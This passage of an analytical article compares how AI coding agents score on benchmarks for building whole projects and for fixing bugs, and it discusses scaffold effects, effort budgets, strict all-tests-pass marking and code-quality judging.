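| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Cursor | 71.1 | 60.2 | 11 | 70.9 |
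| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Augment | 69.1 | 56.8 | 12 | 70.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | 66.9 | 54.5 | 12 | 68.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 in Claude Code | 50.1 | 35.2 | 15 | 50.3 |
| GLM-4.6 in Claude Code | 56.3 | 39.2 | 17 | 58.0 |
| Kimi K2 in Claude Code | 53.5 | 35.6 | 18 | 52.8 |
| GPT-5 in Augment | 77.1 | 57.2 | 20 | 72.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro in GitHub Copilot | 59.2 | 36.4 | 23 | 55.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Codex | 66.1 | 31.9 | 34 | 60.4 |
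| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in GitHub Copilot | 71.1 | 36.6 | 34 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro in Gemini CLI | 74.6 | 35.5 | 39 | 68.6 |

Every agent did worse when it had to start from nothing, and the average execution score fell from about 65 to 50. The average code review score barely changed. The size of the drop in execution score varied widely between scaffolds. Gemini 3 Pro lost one point in Cursor and 39 in Google's own Gemini CLI. With only five creation tasks and one run each, a complete failure on a single task lowers the creation score by up to 20 points, so chance could account for much of this variation.

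The two sets also differ in ways unrelated to the starting code. All five creation tasks are management or storage systems, while none of the completion tasks are. People's solutions are also much longer for the creation tasks, with a median of about 2,094 lines compared with 157 for the completion tasks.

Lu and colleagues averaged each task's scores over five models in Claude Code, and the results suggest that a project's subject greatly affects its difficulty. The agents averaged 98 and 79 on the two storage systems, although both tasks are long and start from scratch. They averaged between 18 and 34 on the three management systems. The lowest average, 9, was for a Python interpreter, which is a completion task. Across all 20 tasks, those with longer solutions tended to have lower scores, but the correlation was weak (−0.34) and could be due to chance.

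The students averaged about 48 on the completion tasks and 45 on the creation tasks, so they found the two sets almost equally hard. They also did worse on the storage systems than on two of the three management systems, the reverse of the agents' results. Something about the creation tasks may therefore be particularly hard for agents. But the comparison is loose, because the students' figures average all their submissions and the agents' figures count only the best.

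Some of the failures came from design decisions. One management task was to rank teams in a programming contest as results came in. The agents re-sorted all the teams after every change, which takes roughly N log N steps for N teams. A better design moves only the affected team, which takes about log N steps. With 10,000 teams, the agents' design takes about 10,000 times as many steps per change, so a program that gives correct rankings can still exceed the time limit. In a bug-fixing task, the original developers would probably have chosen the data structure already.

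Other failures look more like unfinished work than poor design. In a train ticket system, every agent wrote the parts for user accounts and train searches but left out seat management.

Lu and colleagues' headline acceptance rate of 27.38% is the share of individual submissions that passed. Those submissions include early attempts that the agent later improved, so the rate cannot be compared with the share of tasks resolved on SWE-bench or ProgramBench.

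### Effort and budget

Building a whole project should take an agent much more work than making a single change, but the agents in ProgramBench didn't always do much more. Opus 4.7 cost an average of $3.81 per program. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that the model's output alone cost $2.53 per task on Senior SWE-Bench, which sets bug fixes and features in existing codebases. The ProgramBench figure covers input as well as output, so the real difference in effort is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

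ProgramBench's limits rarely forced agents to stop. MirrorCode's leaderboard has much larger limits, and its visible tests give the agent a reason to keep working. Opus 4.7 copied 43% of programs exactly under those conditions. The two benchmarks also use different programs, so effort can't explain the whole difference between that 43% and the zero on ProgramBench.

In ProjDevBench, agents tended to score lower on tasks where they used more tokens (a correlation of −0.73), which shows that they often kept debugging without solving the problem. Hard tasks probably cause both the long attempts and the low scores, so the correlation doesn't show that working longer did any harm.

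### Strict marking

Both SWE-bench and ProgramBench require every test to pass, but this rule is much harsher on a whole project. Suppose a program has 770 hidden tests, the median for ProgramBench, and it passes each one independently with probability 0.999. The chance that it passes them all is

0.999⁷⁷⁰ ≈ 46%

If a program has a 0.999 probability of passing each test, its chance of passing all of ten tests is 0.999¹⁰, or about 99%. If the probability per test falls to 0.99, a program with 770 tests passes them all about once in 2,300 attempts, although it would still look almost perfect to most users.

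A bug-fixing task may also have hundreds of tests, but the agent only has to avoid breaking most of them.

Real tests are not independent, because many of them run the same code. If a program reads dates incorrectly, every test that involves a date may fail together. Suppose the 770 tests form 77 groups of ten, and the tests in a group always pass or fail together. Each test still passes 99.9% of the time, but the chance of a perfect result rises to

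0.999⁷⁷ ≈ 93%

Unusually hard tests have the opposite effect. The best copies of gotree in MirrorCode passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. If each test had independently had a 1 in 2,001 chance of failing, about 37% of such copies would have passed every test. None did, because every agent failed the same obscure test.

Requiring programs to pass every test explains little of Opus 4.7's zero on ProgramBench, since lowering the requirement to 95% of the tests raises its score by only three points. The requirement matters more once agents can build programs that nearly work. A coding leaderboard from the company Snorkel AI scores the same runs in three ways, called core, iso and strict. At its highest listed setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 69.4% on core, 31.6% on iso and 16.3% on strict. The choice of score can also change the ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on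 core, at 74.0%, but lower on strict, at 14.3%.

### Marking the quality of a fix

Bug-fixing scores can fall just as sharply when the marking gets stricter. Senior SWE-Bench gives each attempt two results. A basic solve means that the agent's change passes the tests of behaviour. A tasteful solve also has to satisfy rubrics and LLM judges that look for unnecessary code and for departures from the project's usual practices. Ehrenberg's results from early July 2026 show how many working changes fail the second check:

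| Model | Basic solve | Tasteful solve |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.5 fell from first place to last. METR (2025) found a similar problem with early-2025 agents on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents' code often worked, but people couldn't use it as it stood because of missing tests, poor formatting or low quality.

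The exact size of this penalty is uncertain. At the end of July, Ehrenberg published new results, with three attempts per task and two models as judges. GPT-5.5's tasteful score almost doubled, to 29.5%. The larger set of eligible tasks or a different reasoning setting might explain the rise. The change of judges doesn't, because the new ones were slightly harsher than the old one.

In the new results, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had a tasteful score of 34.7%, or 33 of 95 tasks. Only 13 tasks were solved by all three models, while 55 were solved by at least one.

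ProgramBench has no such check, so an agent can put an entire database in one file and still get full marks if the program behaves correctly. John Yang, one of its developers, told Snorkel AI in an interview that scoring 80% with single-file Python programs would be meaningful, but that researchers could ask more of models. ProgramBench is stricter than Senior SWE-Bench about behaviour but more lenient about everything else.

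The scoring method can reverse the usual order of difficulty. Opus 4.7 scored 18.1% on Senior SWE-Bench's tasteful measure but 43% on MirrorCode. Opus 5 passed the basic tests on 62.1% of Senior SWE-Bench tasks but resolved 67.7% of the whole projects in E2E-SWE, where a detailed specification covers almost everything the tests check.

### A distinct ability or a longer job

These results may mean that building a whole project takes an ability that bug fixing doesn't test, such as designing a system or deciding what to work on next. If so, models that are equally good at fixing bugs should sometimes perform very differently on whole projects.

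Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into an index of general capability, on which Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both score 156. In Epoch AI's tests, the two models were only three points apart on SWE-bench Verified, but Opus 4.6 scored 33% on MirrorCode and Gemini scored 9%. Scores near the top of a scale tend to bunch together, so odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) give a fairer comparison. Opus 4.6's odds of success were about 1.2 times Gemini's on SWE-bench Verified and five times Gemini's on MirrorCode.

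GPT-5.4 scored four points higher than Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro but did worse on ProgramBench, where it passed an average of 38.3% of the tests, compared with 52.0% for Opus 4.6.

That reversal may come from how long each model kept testing and repairing its work, rather than from a difference in design skill. GPT-5.4 averaged 16 model calls per program, while Opus 4.6 averaged 260. GPT-5.5 later succeeded on one program but needed higher reasoning settings to do so, which also fits this explanation. Repeated testing and repair matter less for a 33-line bug fix.

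The other reading is that whole projects require the same skills as bug fixes, but for longer and under stricter marking. The 0.9% estimate for 36 consecutive pieces shows that length alone could produce scores near zero. The results for E2E-SWE and Senior SWE-Bench also fit this reading, because a clearly specified project can be easier for a model than a demanding change to existing code.

The rise in MirrorCode's best score to 98% is further evidence for it. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark to predict a model's score from its index. Where the curve is steep, a modest general improvement can take a model from rarely succeeding to almost always succeeding. The best index is now 173, compared with 157 for Opus 4.7, so general improvement could explain the rise without a separate breakthrough in software design. But developers may also have trained newer models specifically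 on long projects, and we can't tell from the scores whether they did.

The second reading probably explains most of the gap. The first better explains why some models rank differently on the two kinds of benchmark, though the ability involved may be sustained checking more than design. The scores can't show which ability matters more. In SWE-bench, ProgramBench and MirrorCode, a poor design loses points only if it makes a test fail. ProjDevBench and Senior SWE-Bench also grade code quality, but code review counts for only 20% of a ProjDevBench score, and Senior SWE-Bench doesn't include whole projects.

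A better experiment would keep the programs, tests, budget and feedback the same and vary only how much code agents start with. Researchers could give agents a complete codebase with one fault, then the same codebase with a module missing, then only half of it, and finally an empty folder. If success fell steadily as agents had to write more, the amount of code would be the likely cause. A sudden drop at the empty folder would be much stronger evidence that starting a project takes a separate ability. ProjDevBench could support part of this comparison by offering each of its 20 tasks both with and without starting code.
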